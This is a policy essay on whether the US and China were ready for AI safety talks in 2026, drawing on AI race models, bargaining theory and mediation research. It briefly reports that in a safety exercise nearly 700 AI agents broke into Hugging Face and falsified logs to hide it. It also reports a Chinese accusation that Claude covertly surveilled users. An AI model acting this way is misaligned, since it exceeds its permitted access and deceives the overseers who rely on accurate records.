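*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors would cut their precautions when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

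Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

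s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as enmity (e) times the number of teams (n), every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With two teams and μ = 1, that probability falls from 50 per cent at an enmity of 1 to zero at an enmity of 0.5, so less hostility could make the race safe without a treaty.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 2.

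| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more teams, or more knowledge of their capabilities, usually makes the race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates proposals to begin talks with an exchange of information. However, the model assumes that teams already know how dangerous their choices are, so it does not cover warnings about accidents or lessons from testing. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

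Later models changed the assumptions about risk and time. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, in which careful teams spend resources on safety and move more slowly, while a careless team risks a setback that hurts only itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others find out about the carelessness and refuse to use the product. If a careless team works 50 per cent faster than a careful rival and the two share the market in proportion to speed, the careless team takes 60 per cent instead of 50. Leaving aside the resources spent on safety and the prize for finishing first, a chance of exposure above one in six outweighs this advantage. Reliable detection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each team does better by being careful.

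*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. They race indefinitely, but only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas secrecy reduces the danger in an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results probably differ because each team in the earlier model chooses only once, while firms that slow down together must keep checking on each other.

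If Fudenberg and Koh are right, fear of a shared disaster could push rivals in AI to negotiate, as a hurting stalemate does in a war. However, Fernández Domingos and Han announced in advance that they would compare behaviour at different levels of risk, and their experimental data did not support the difference they expected. This is a reason to doubt that governments will slow down simply because the danger grows, though it does not prove that people ignore risk.

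### Does a long future help?

In the games above, each state chooses between restraint and racing, and what counts as restraint is assumed to be agreed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments can write almost any agreement in many ways and will disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over the terms before they face the temptation to cheat.

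In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, but both would rather have either deal than none. Each holds out, though delay hurts it, until one concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a state that cheats gains until the other notices. Scholars of cooperation had long argued that such agreements last if states care enough about the future, because a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon accepts this but adds that a state that cares about the future will also bargain harder, because it will enjoy good terms for longer and waiting does it relatively little harm.

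If neither side concedes at once, the average delay is

T = D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)],

where D is the yearly difference in value between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. In an example of Fearon's, D is 1 and each state loses 5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay is 1/(0.10 × 10) = 1 year. At 2 per cent, it would be five years.

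Fearon illustrates this with the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. Trump's remarks about leading China fit the same reasoning. A government that expects to be stronger next year may postpone an agreement it would eventually accept.

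States also have no reason to bargain seriously over promises they cannot check. Fearon expects them instead to discuss how checking might work, sign something vague, or not talk at all. In the 1950s the Soviets refused on-site inspections because they thought the inspectors would spy, and much arms control diplomacy was propaganda. Reconnaissance satellites later made serious bargaining over missile limits possible. On this account, governments that cannot yet inspect each other's AI development would talk mainly about methods and principles, much as the United States and China have done.

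The model allows only two deals, and Fearon admits that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can split the difference. But Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, found experimental support for a related claim that when bargaining strength changes over time, a greater likelihood of future dealings makes outcomes less efficient, because the parties find it harder to commit. Each new generation of AI models could shift bargaining strength.

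In *Political leadership and regime formation*, the American political scientist Oran Young (1991) argues that parties can agree more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty". When they find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time, they do not know which terms to fight for. A government that cannot tell whether its own companies or its rival's will have the next serious accident has reason to want a warning system that is fair to both. If it waits until it knows, it may want a system that suits only the side that receives the warnings.

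Fearon and Young are partly writing about different kinds of uncertainty. In one version of Fearon's model, each state is unsure how badly its rival needs an agreement and can hold out to prove that it can manage without one, which delays agreement. In Young's account, the parties are unsure what they themselves will gain, which makes agreement easier. On AI, governments are probably most unsure what they would gain from cooperating on accidents and least unsure what they would gain from limits on training, because each can easily guess whether a cap would protect its lead or keep it in second place. Young's argument therefore supports early talks on incident warnings much better than early talks on limits.

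Agreements made while governments are unsure how the terms will affect them may also fail once they find out. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) uses the term "dead letter regimes" for written rules that the parties do not expect one another to follow. A warning system could become one if the first government to suffer an embarrassing accident kept it secret.

### Did the incidents of 2026 prompt the talks?

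The AI incidents of July to September 2026 may be examples of what Zartman calls a recently avoided catastrophe. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later disclosed a breach of its health portal. In late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents.

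Trump and Xi had agreed in May, two months before the break-in, to hold an official dialogue, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. At most, the incidents affected how urgently the two governments pursued the dialogue and what they put on its agenda.

Officials' statements afterwards do not suggest that they had become less willing to compete. At the end of August, the account affiliated with Chinese state television set its condition about American companies. In mid-September, ABC News reported Trump's view that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and Bessent said that America needed more open-source models to counter China. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". None of these remarks, as ABC News reported them, presented the break-in as a reason to negotiate. Cui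 Tiankai did speak of a growing need for cooperation, but he was no longer China's ambassador to Washington.

One possible reason is that the incidents did not look like a near miss for both sides. A catastrophe makes a conflict ripe for negotiation only if each side takes it as a warning about its own course. Beijing could blame an American company and conclude that Washington should control its own industry, which is close to what the August condition required. Washington could treat the break-in as a security failure for OpenAI to fix.

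The incidents more plausibly influenced the subject of the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the new channel. An agent did this at Hugging Face, and Bessent proposed an alert system about two months later. But a summit was also approaching and American developers were publicly warning about AI, and either could have had the same effect. Testimony from negotiators that the break-in changed their position would be better evidence of its influence. A draft of the proposal from before July would show that the break-in had not changed their position.

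A shock can help governments that have prepared for one. Governments concluded conventions on nuclear accidents in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. Young, in *The politics of international regime formation*, points to earlier legal developments and suggests that Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, did much to promote the conventions. He also warns that a crisis may affect an existing arrangement differently from a new one. When the number of northern fur seals fell sharply in the 1980s, many American animal rights advocates decided that the international agreement on the seals was inadequate, and the United States refused to ratify its extension.

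The incident channel has less groundwork in place. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

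## How can each party's readiness be assessed separately?

A channel for AI incidents would need a working office at both ends, so one well-prepared government could not make up for an unprepared one. A convener can look for the gaps by asking whether each party wants to change the present situation, whether it thinks talks could succeed, whether its negotiators can commit their own side, and whether it has the means to do what it would be promising. The first two questions cover motivation and optimism, which make up readiness in Pruitt's sense, and the last two cover parts of capacity.

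Spector's *Negotiation Readiness in the Development Context* (2002) added capacity to ripeness theory, borrowing the military idea that readiness means both the will and the ability to act. In Gunter's summary, Spector thinks a party without enough negotiating skill and resources will avoid talks even if it is otherwise willing, because it fears a better-prepared opponent will exploit it. A small state with no technical advisers might therefore look uninterested in AI talks when it is only afraid of being outmatched. In that case, lending it advisers would help more than pressuring it.

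The Israeli-Palestinian talks that US Secretary of State John Kerry led in 2013 and 2014 illustrate why a convener should assess each party separately. Oliver Ramsbotham and Amira Schiff studied why the talks failed, and according to the War Prevention Initiative's digest of their research, both parties had an alternative they preferred. The Palestinians preferred to put pressure on Israel through international institutions, and Israel preferred the status quo. Both leaders were also weak at home, and neither party believed the other was serious. A convener who asked only whether the conflict was ripe would have learned that it wasn't, but not that the two parties needed different reasons to come. Ramsbotham and Schiff made their diagnosis after the talks had failed, which is much easier than making it beforehand.

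The convener also has to repeat the questions for each subject, since a government may be eager for incident warnings but firmly against limits on training. The parties must also mean the same thing by each subject. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who has studied the AI talks as a fellow of the research organisation GovAI, notes that Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". Such words can refer to protecting users, or protecting a country's technology industry and national security from foreign threats. Two governments may therefore sincerely say they are ready to discuss AI safety but have different talks in mind.

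### What should the convener look for?

Zartman and de Soto's *Timing Mediation Initiatives* advises mediators to look first for objective signs of a stalemate, and then to assess how much it hurts the parties and how they perceive it. A convener of AI talks would need a different list of signs, because the parties are not in a stalemate. The table below suggests one.

| Question | Encouraging signs | Why they might mislead |
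|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Leaders admit that the present course is costly or risky; the party has already accepted a cost for the sake of talks | Outsiders may be applying pressure that will soon stop |
| Optimism | Leaders have begun to speak differently about the other side; private messages match public ones | The messages may all come from one enthusiastic official |
| Authority at home | The government has named a lead agency; its delegates can make commitments; rival factions support the talks | The lead agency may have no power over the bodies that matter |
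| Means to deliver | The party has a budget, people who test models, and a law that makes companies report incidents | The office may exist only on paper |

The sacrifices a party has already made to cooperate are better evidence of its motivation than its speeches. For example, a government might make an embarrassing incident public or share a test result that its companies wanted to keep secret. Money spent on the AI race may be evidence of the opposite. Gunter describes Christopher Mitchell's "entrapment" model, in which parties treat their losses as investments that only a complete victory can justify. The more they have lost, the more reason they see to continue, until at some point they stop justifying what they have spent and try to save what is left.

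Parties can be ready to negotiate for different reasons. In the talks that ended the Vietnam War, according to Gunter, Pruitt found that the United States was in a hurting stalemate while North Vietnam was attracted by an opportunity. A convener who looked for a hurting stalemate on both sides would have wrongly concluded that North Vietnam was not ready.

On optimism, Zartman notes that leaders are especially likely to reveal what they think of a deal when their judgment changes. Comparing a government's private messages with its public statements also helps. A government that praises the talks in public but tells the other side privately that nothing will come of them is probably praising them only for an audience. If it attacks them in public but asks for them in private, it may be ready for a secret conversation but not yet for one that its voters or rival factions could see. A second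 secret channel, like those in Pruitt's three cases, helps a party judge whether the other side's representative is honest and well informed.

Analysts often judge a government's intentions by whom it sends to a meeting, but even this simple sign can be hard to read. Accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks disagree about how much technical expertise the Americans brought. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the Chinese delegates wanted the United States to lift its export controls, but a convener should be cautious about inferring what anyone at the talks wanted if well-informed observers cannot agree on who attended.

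The authority to make a deal is easy to confuse with the means to deliver on it. Before the Oslo talks, Israel was negotiating with Palestinian moderates, who were willing to make a deal but proved unable to make progress without the PLO's approval. Israel then turned to the PLO, which had the authority to agree. Israel also expected the PLO to help prevent another uprising and hold back Hamas, but Pruitt writes that in the long run the PLO was unwilling or unable to do so.

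To assess whether a government has the means to deliver, the convener can use Asia Society's checklist of the functions it needs for frontier AI: technical evaluation, national security review, a grasp of the consequences for industry, diplomatic coordination and political authorization. Neither Washington nor Beijing has one institution that combines all five. The convener would then have to find out whether the arrangements work. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after a Chinese balloon entered American airspace, the US defense secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The convener of an incident channel could ask for an unannounced test call at night and time the reply.

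### Can the leaders bring their own side along?

In 1988, the American political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one level and with their own legislatures, agencies and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that its domestic players would accept. An agreement can last only if it lies inside every party's win-set.

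In the earlier example of warnings before the release of a powerful model, government A wanted at least 10 days' notice and government B would give no more than 30. Suppose that 30 days is the limit for B's president, but that B's legislature, which must pass the law, would accept no more than 15. The bargaining range is then only 10 to 15 days. If the legislature's limit is 8 days, no agreement is possible, however well the two presidents get on. B's president might still promise 20 days and then fail to get the law passed. Putnam called this involuntary defection, though a suspicious partner may mistake it for deliberate cheating.

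A convener should list everyone whose cooperation the agreement needs, whether or not they have a formal vote. For an agreement to share incident warnings, this might include the intelligence service that first hears of an attack and the company whose model was involved. If any of them can block a warning, the president's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the country can deliver it.

Putnam's work also gives a reason not to treat the answers as fixed, which is that negotiations can change what is possible at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to raise its domestic oil prices. Putnam argued that people in each government already wanted these policies but could not have pushed them through without foreign demands. An assessment before Bonn might have found that neither leader had the authority to do what he later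 did.

The other reason is that a leader's weakness at home can help in bargaining. If B's president convinces A that the legislature will reject anything over 12 days, A may settle for 12. The president therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the legislature's opposition, so the convener should ask the legislators themselves. They may exaggerate too, but they would have to do it in front of their own president.

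### Who should carry out the assessment?

A party knows its own motives and capacity best, but it also has the most reason to misreport them. Its representatives may also be mistaken. Asia Society warns, for instance, that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. Self-assessment is more useful for helping a party work out what it wants than for informing others. Ramsbotham and Schiff recommend an "open and inclusive" debate within each party about its goals and alternatives before formal negotiations begin. The party need not publish its answers, but if it keeps them private, it may be tempted to give the convener only the flattering ones.

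A mediator can talk to all sides and compare what they say, but may see readiness that isn't there because mediators want their talks to happen. Ramsbotham and Schiff argue that no third party is ever fully neutral, since even one that only wants a settlement is trying to change the parties' calculations. They also found that Kerry contributed to his own failure because his schedule was too ambitious, the parties thought he had favourites, and his team did not show that it understood the conflict. USIP's *Managing a Mediation Process* sensibly has mediators check their own readiness before the conflict's.

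A rival has spies and analysts who can assess a party's readiness, and a strong interest in getting the assessment right. But it also gains by announcing a low score, because it can then blame the other party for the delay or demand a concession as proof of good faith. The rival's private opinion is still useful evidence about the rival itself. If B is sure that A is insincere, B's optimism is low, even if B is wrong about A.

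An outside panel has less to gain from the result, but it has less information because its members rely on public documents and whatever the parties show them. A convener who picks the members can also influence the assessment without telling anyone what to write.

The convener could combine these views by letting each party submit evidence, having a panel check it, and giving the party a chance to correct mistakes. Rivals could submit evidence too, but should not decide whether anyone passes. The panel should record its reasons and disagreements along with the score, so a party that fails knows what to change. If a party is not ready for formal talks, another format may suit it. ZIF's *Mediation Potential Screening*, a decision tree for mediators, directs them to consider other formats, including mediation at other levels of society, when official mediation has failed or is impossible.

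### What did experts think of talks between Washington and Beijing?

Kimmel's poll, published shortly before the leaders' planned September 2026 meeting, shows how much the choice of assessors can matter. He asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for a US-China dialogue on AI safety. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six took part in Track II dialogues or worked on AI safety.

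Each topic was rated from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China dialogues have failed. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent, which presumably means above the scale's midpoint of 3. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an understanding with China. The other was the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. Kimmel comments that the software topic might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered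 the topics more urgent.

Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the topics on weapons, biosecurity and non-state actors did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. He recommends starting with a working group in this area that shares information neither government loses much by disclosing, then gradually moves to closer cooperation. Open-source software was not on the list, although the former officials thought it was one of the two most feasible topics.

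The poll is too small to settle the order of the topics. If one person changes a rating from 1 to 5, the average rises by 0.57 points in a group of seven and 0.67 in a group of six. Kimmel found the former officials through his professional connections, and the Track II participants through his connections and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. All the former officials were American, so the poll doesn't show how Chinese officials would have answered.

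The two groups may also have been biased in opposite directions. Former officials remember how often past dialogues collapsed. China suspended several after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Participants in Track II dialogues presumably believe that talking helps, and few of them have had to win a hostile ministry's approval for an agreement. The former officials' judgment of feasibility probably deserves more weight because they have taken part in official talks, but those talks were about subjects other than frontier AI.

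More importantly for a convener, the experts rated each topic but did not rate the parties separately. A low feasibility rating could mean that Beijing is unwilling, that Washington lacks the authority or that neither trusts the other. To assess each government's readiness, Kimmel would have had to ask the four questions about both governments for each of the twelve topics, producing 96 ratings per expert instead of 24.

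### Why do averages mislead?

Combining the parties' scores into one number can hide a party that is not ready to negotiate. Suppose a panel scores government A at 0.9 on both motivation and optimism, so its readiness is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Government B scores 0.3 on motivation and 0.2 on optimism, so its readiness is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Their average is (0.81 + 0.06)/2 = 0.435, which is above a bar of 0.30 even though B is far below it. A's high score can't make up for B's low one, because A cannot sign an agreement for B.

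The larger the group, the more easily an average hides an unready party. If four governments score 0.81 and B still scores 0.06, the average rises to 0.66 even though B is no readier than before. The convener should compare each party's score with the bar and report the lowest score along with the name of the party. An average also hides the political decision about whether the talks need that party.

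Averaging scores within a party is just as misleading. Imagine a government that scores 0.9 for motivation, optimism and authority but 0.1 for the means to deliver, because it has no way to make its companies report incidents. Its average of 0.7 looks good, yet the government could not run an incident channel.

It is better to multiply only motivation and optimism, as Pruitt's theory suggests, and to set separate minimums for authority and for the means to deliver, than to multiply all four scores. Multiplying all four would expose the missing means, but it would also lower a party's result simply because more scores are multiplied. A party that scores 0.7 on everything gets 0.49 when the panel multiplies two scores and 0.24 when it multiplies four, so it would pass a bar of 0.30 with two scores and fail with four.

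The minimum readiness required of each party should depend on what the parties are about to do. A government without an incident-reporting law can still compare testing methods with others, but it should not promise to report every serious incident within 24 hours.

All these numbers look more precise than they are, because a government's optimism can't be measured directly. They are mainly useful for helping panel members identify exactly where they disagree. If one member gives a party 0.2 for authority and another gives it 0.8, they can look for the evidence that led them to different scores.

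### How often would the assessment be wrong?

When few parties are ready, many of those that pass even a fairly good test will not be. Suppose that 30 out of 100 parties are ready and that the test is right 80 per cent of the time, both for parties that are ready and for those that are not. Then 24 of the 30 ready parties would pass, but so would 14 of the 70 that are not ready. Of the 38 parties admitted, 14, or about 37 per cent, would not be ready.

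The result depends heavily on how many parties were ready to begin with. If 70 of the 100 had been ready, about 90 per cent of those that passed the same test would have been ready.

A different error appears when talks can start only if several parties pass a readiness test. Suppose five parties are all ready, each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and errors are independent across parties. The chance that all five pass is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the convener would postpone talks that could have started about two times out of three.

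The convener might try to get more reliable results by testing each party twice. The table shows the outcomes if 30 per cent of parties are ready and each test is still right 80 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Share of passing parties that are ready | Chance that five ready parties all pass |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 63% | 33% |
| Two tests, and a party must pass both | 87% | 11% |
| Two tests, and a party must pass at least one | 53% | 82% |

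A stricter rule keeps out more parties that are not ready but makes it much less likely that five ready ones can start. The convener has to decide whether admitting an unready party or holding up ready ones would do more harm. One participant who is not serious probably matters little in a seminar on testing methods, so the lenient rule makes sense there, but matters a great deal in a treaty under which governments reveal weaknesses in their defences. The calculation also assumes that the second test does not repeat the errors of the first, but it probably will if both panels read the same press statements.

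The 80 per cent is only an assumption, and it may be too high. In a study of the communist insurgency in the Philippines from 1972 to 1992, Daniel Druckman and Justin Green used changes in each side's power and legitimacy to try to predict when it would negotiate. At one point the government was gaining both while the insurgents were losing both, and later the positions were reversed. According to Gunter, the model predicted negotiations each time, with each side acting from triumph or desperation, but none began. Gunter suggests that the stronger side had little motivation to talk and the weaker side had little optimism. Asking about motivation and optimism separately might have caught the error. Gunter found the opposite error in Northern Ireland, which was ripe although the theory had predicted that it was not.

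### What if a party is pretending?

The mistakes discussed so far are honest ones, but parties also have reasons to deceive. In 1998 Oliver Richmond, a scholar of peace processes, used the phrase "devious objectives" for what parties may want from mediation other than a settlement, such as time, recognition, an ally, or a way to avoid damaging concessions. Kimmel sees similar motives in AI diplomacy, where Washington and Beijing may each want to add something positive to the communiqué of a tense summit, look like a responsible power, or stall binding rules. Zartman notes that true and false motives may be mixed even in the negotiators' own minds, so catching them in a lie would not always show what they want.

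Signs of readiness are harder to fake when they require a sacrifice. Suppose a sincere government expects a benefit worth 10 from an agreement, while an insincere one expects a benefit worth 3 from being seen negotiating. Both will issue a friendly statement, because it requires no sacrifice. If the convener asks for a reporting law that imposes a burden of 4 on either government, the sincere one still gains 6, but the insincere one would lose 1 and will probably stay away. This works only if the convener knows roughly how large that burden is for each party. One government may have to fight its legislature for months, while another can issue the same rule in an afternoon and enforce it only when it likes.

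To win concessions, parties may also pretend to be less interested than they are. For example, a convener might offer to pay for a testing office, worth 3 to a reluctant government, if that government joins the talks. A government that expects to gain 10 from the talks can get that by joining at once. If it pretends to be reluctant, it gets 13 when the convener pays for the office and nothing when the others go ahead without it. Pretending is the better choice if the chance that the convener pays is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. The governments most likely to feign reluctance are therefore those that everyone considers indispensable.

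Feigned reluctance is hard to distinguish from real reluctance because both lead to refusals. A government that refuses in public while quietly hiring testers, drafting a reporting law or asking who will chair the meeting is probably more interested than it admits. Objections that disappear when the offer improves also suggest feigned reluctance, although a better offer might persuade a government with sincere doubts too.

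The convener can give governments less reason to pretend they aren't ready. If every participant gets help with its testing office, a government gains nothing by failing the assessment. A credible starting date also helps, because a government that holds out for more then risks being left out. Neither measure works well on a government that knows talks would be pointless without it.

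## How ready were the United States and China when their 2026 AI talks began?

Talks on frontier AI would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed away, so both governments could look reluctant in 2026 without much risk. They often did, even while their officials were arranging to meet. Their actions are therefore better evidence of readiness than their public statements.

### Two years between meetings

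The Geneva meeting of May 2024 grew partly out of an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI in national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had convened since 2019, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The experts kept talking after Geneva. The two governments issued their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but held no second round of AI talks.

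By the spring of 2026, people in each country had begun to worry about the other's models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. They also say the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed the US administration enough that it considered reviewing new models before release. According to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report, Chinese officials feared that someone would use Mythos against their country and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes. Both governments therefore had a reason to learn about the other's models, but not necessarily to limit their own.

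Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

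Outside observers disagreed about the prospects. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term outlook for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Preparations continued into the summer. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the talks to the Trump administration's fear that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls, but thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If Chinese leaders shared these views, they had reason to hold out for better terms, as in Fearon's model.

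### The condition of 30 August

Yuyuan Tantian's post of 30 August, titled "Anthropic has caught the American disease", accused Anthropic's Claude of overstepping the limits on user data and of covert surveillance. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The post's larger complaint was that Washington was turning its own safety limits into default rules for the whole world. According to the post, American proposals for "control" would make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined. It therefore called on all participants to jointly draw the line between genuine security threats and technological competition.

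This is the clearest form of Beijing's fear of containment. A Chinese official could take the risk of runaway models seriously and still suspect that rules about it would be written to slow China down. The suspicion grew in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown but wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to ABC News.

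The condition was vague. American companies had to face "the same" safety, disclosure and audit rules, but it is unclear from the published excerpts whether this meant the same rules as Chinese companies or the same rules that Washington wanted for China. The first reading would have required a change in American regulation, while the second might only have required Washington to show that it was not exempting its own companies. It is also unclear from the excerpts who would judge the proof.

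Beijing also avoided making the demand officially. It came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that Bloomberg describes as frequently signaling official policy thinking. If the foreign ministry had made the demand, it might have had to withdraw the condition publicly before meeting the Americans, whereas the account could stop mentioning it.

### The first exchange

Three weeks later, on 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, who is China's lead on trade with the United States. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent mentioned risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Jamieson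 Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on advanced AI chips were not on the agenda.

Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher, said that Track II participants had discussed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents before one was proposed, according to Phoenix's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制* (2026). He thought it technically feasible if the governments first settled its scope and the points of contact. He advised against seeking a comprehensive agreement or a grand bargain on AI, and wanted the governments to discuss each issue separately on the basis of reciprocity.

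On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using this mechanism may have helped Beijing, which in July was still deciding whom to send to AI talks, because the trade negotiators were travelling to New York anyway. But it also put economic officials in charge of a subject that requires people who test AI models.

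### What did they agree on in Washington?

The main American document is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which sets up the Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provides for a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the channel. The Americans did not specify which agencies would run it, how it would work or which incidents would justify using it.

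The two governments agreed on the existence of the dialogue and the channel, but their descriptions of the talks differed throughout the year.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A package of practical deals | A doctrine of strategic stability, and a formal dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | A proposal to report AI incidents to each other | A first dialogue on AI, held within the trade consultations |
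| Washington, 24–25 September | A dialogue on "super intelligence", which Trump wanted to leave "exactly where it is" | A dialogue on AI, which Xi wanted to keep under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", and people involved in military decisions | Coordination against AI safety risks, and human control in general |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Chinese media continued to refer to AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that the channel would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. But the governments had not defined what counted as an incident, so an official who took the new term literally might think such an attack too ordinary to report.

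Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence where it was and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His claim about China is harder to accept. Xi did not confirm it in his remarks at the White House, where he said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". China also already regulates its AI companies. Trump may have meant only that neither government wanted an international limit on development.

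After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian became much friendlier. In its later post, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier and that both sides were willing. It proposed three subjects for November:

- a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- the scope, deadlines and procedure for reporting incidents, and what should happen if a government fails to report one
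- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

The post did not repeat the August condition. Its optimism came from conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and participants in Track II dialogues, among others. Such people are likely to favour cooperation, as Kimmel's Track II group did. The post also cited someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team, who said there had been very little time in September and the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. This is better evidence of Beijing's intentions, though the source was anonymous.

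### Chip controls as an obstacle

Before the governments could do so, the dispute over chips got worse. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised that its rules did not cover such rentals, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

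On 16 November the bureau released a rule to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

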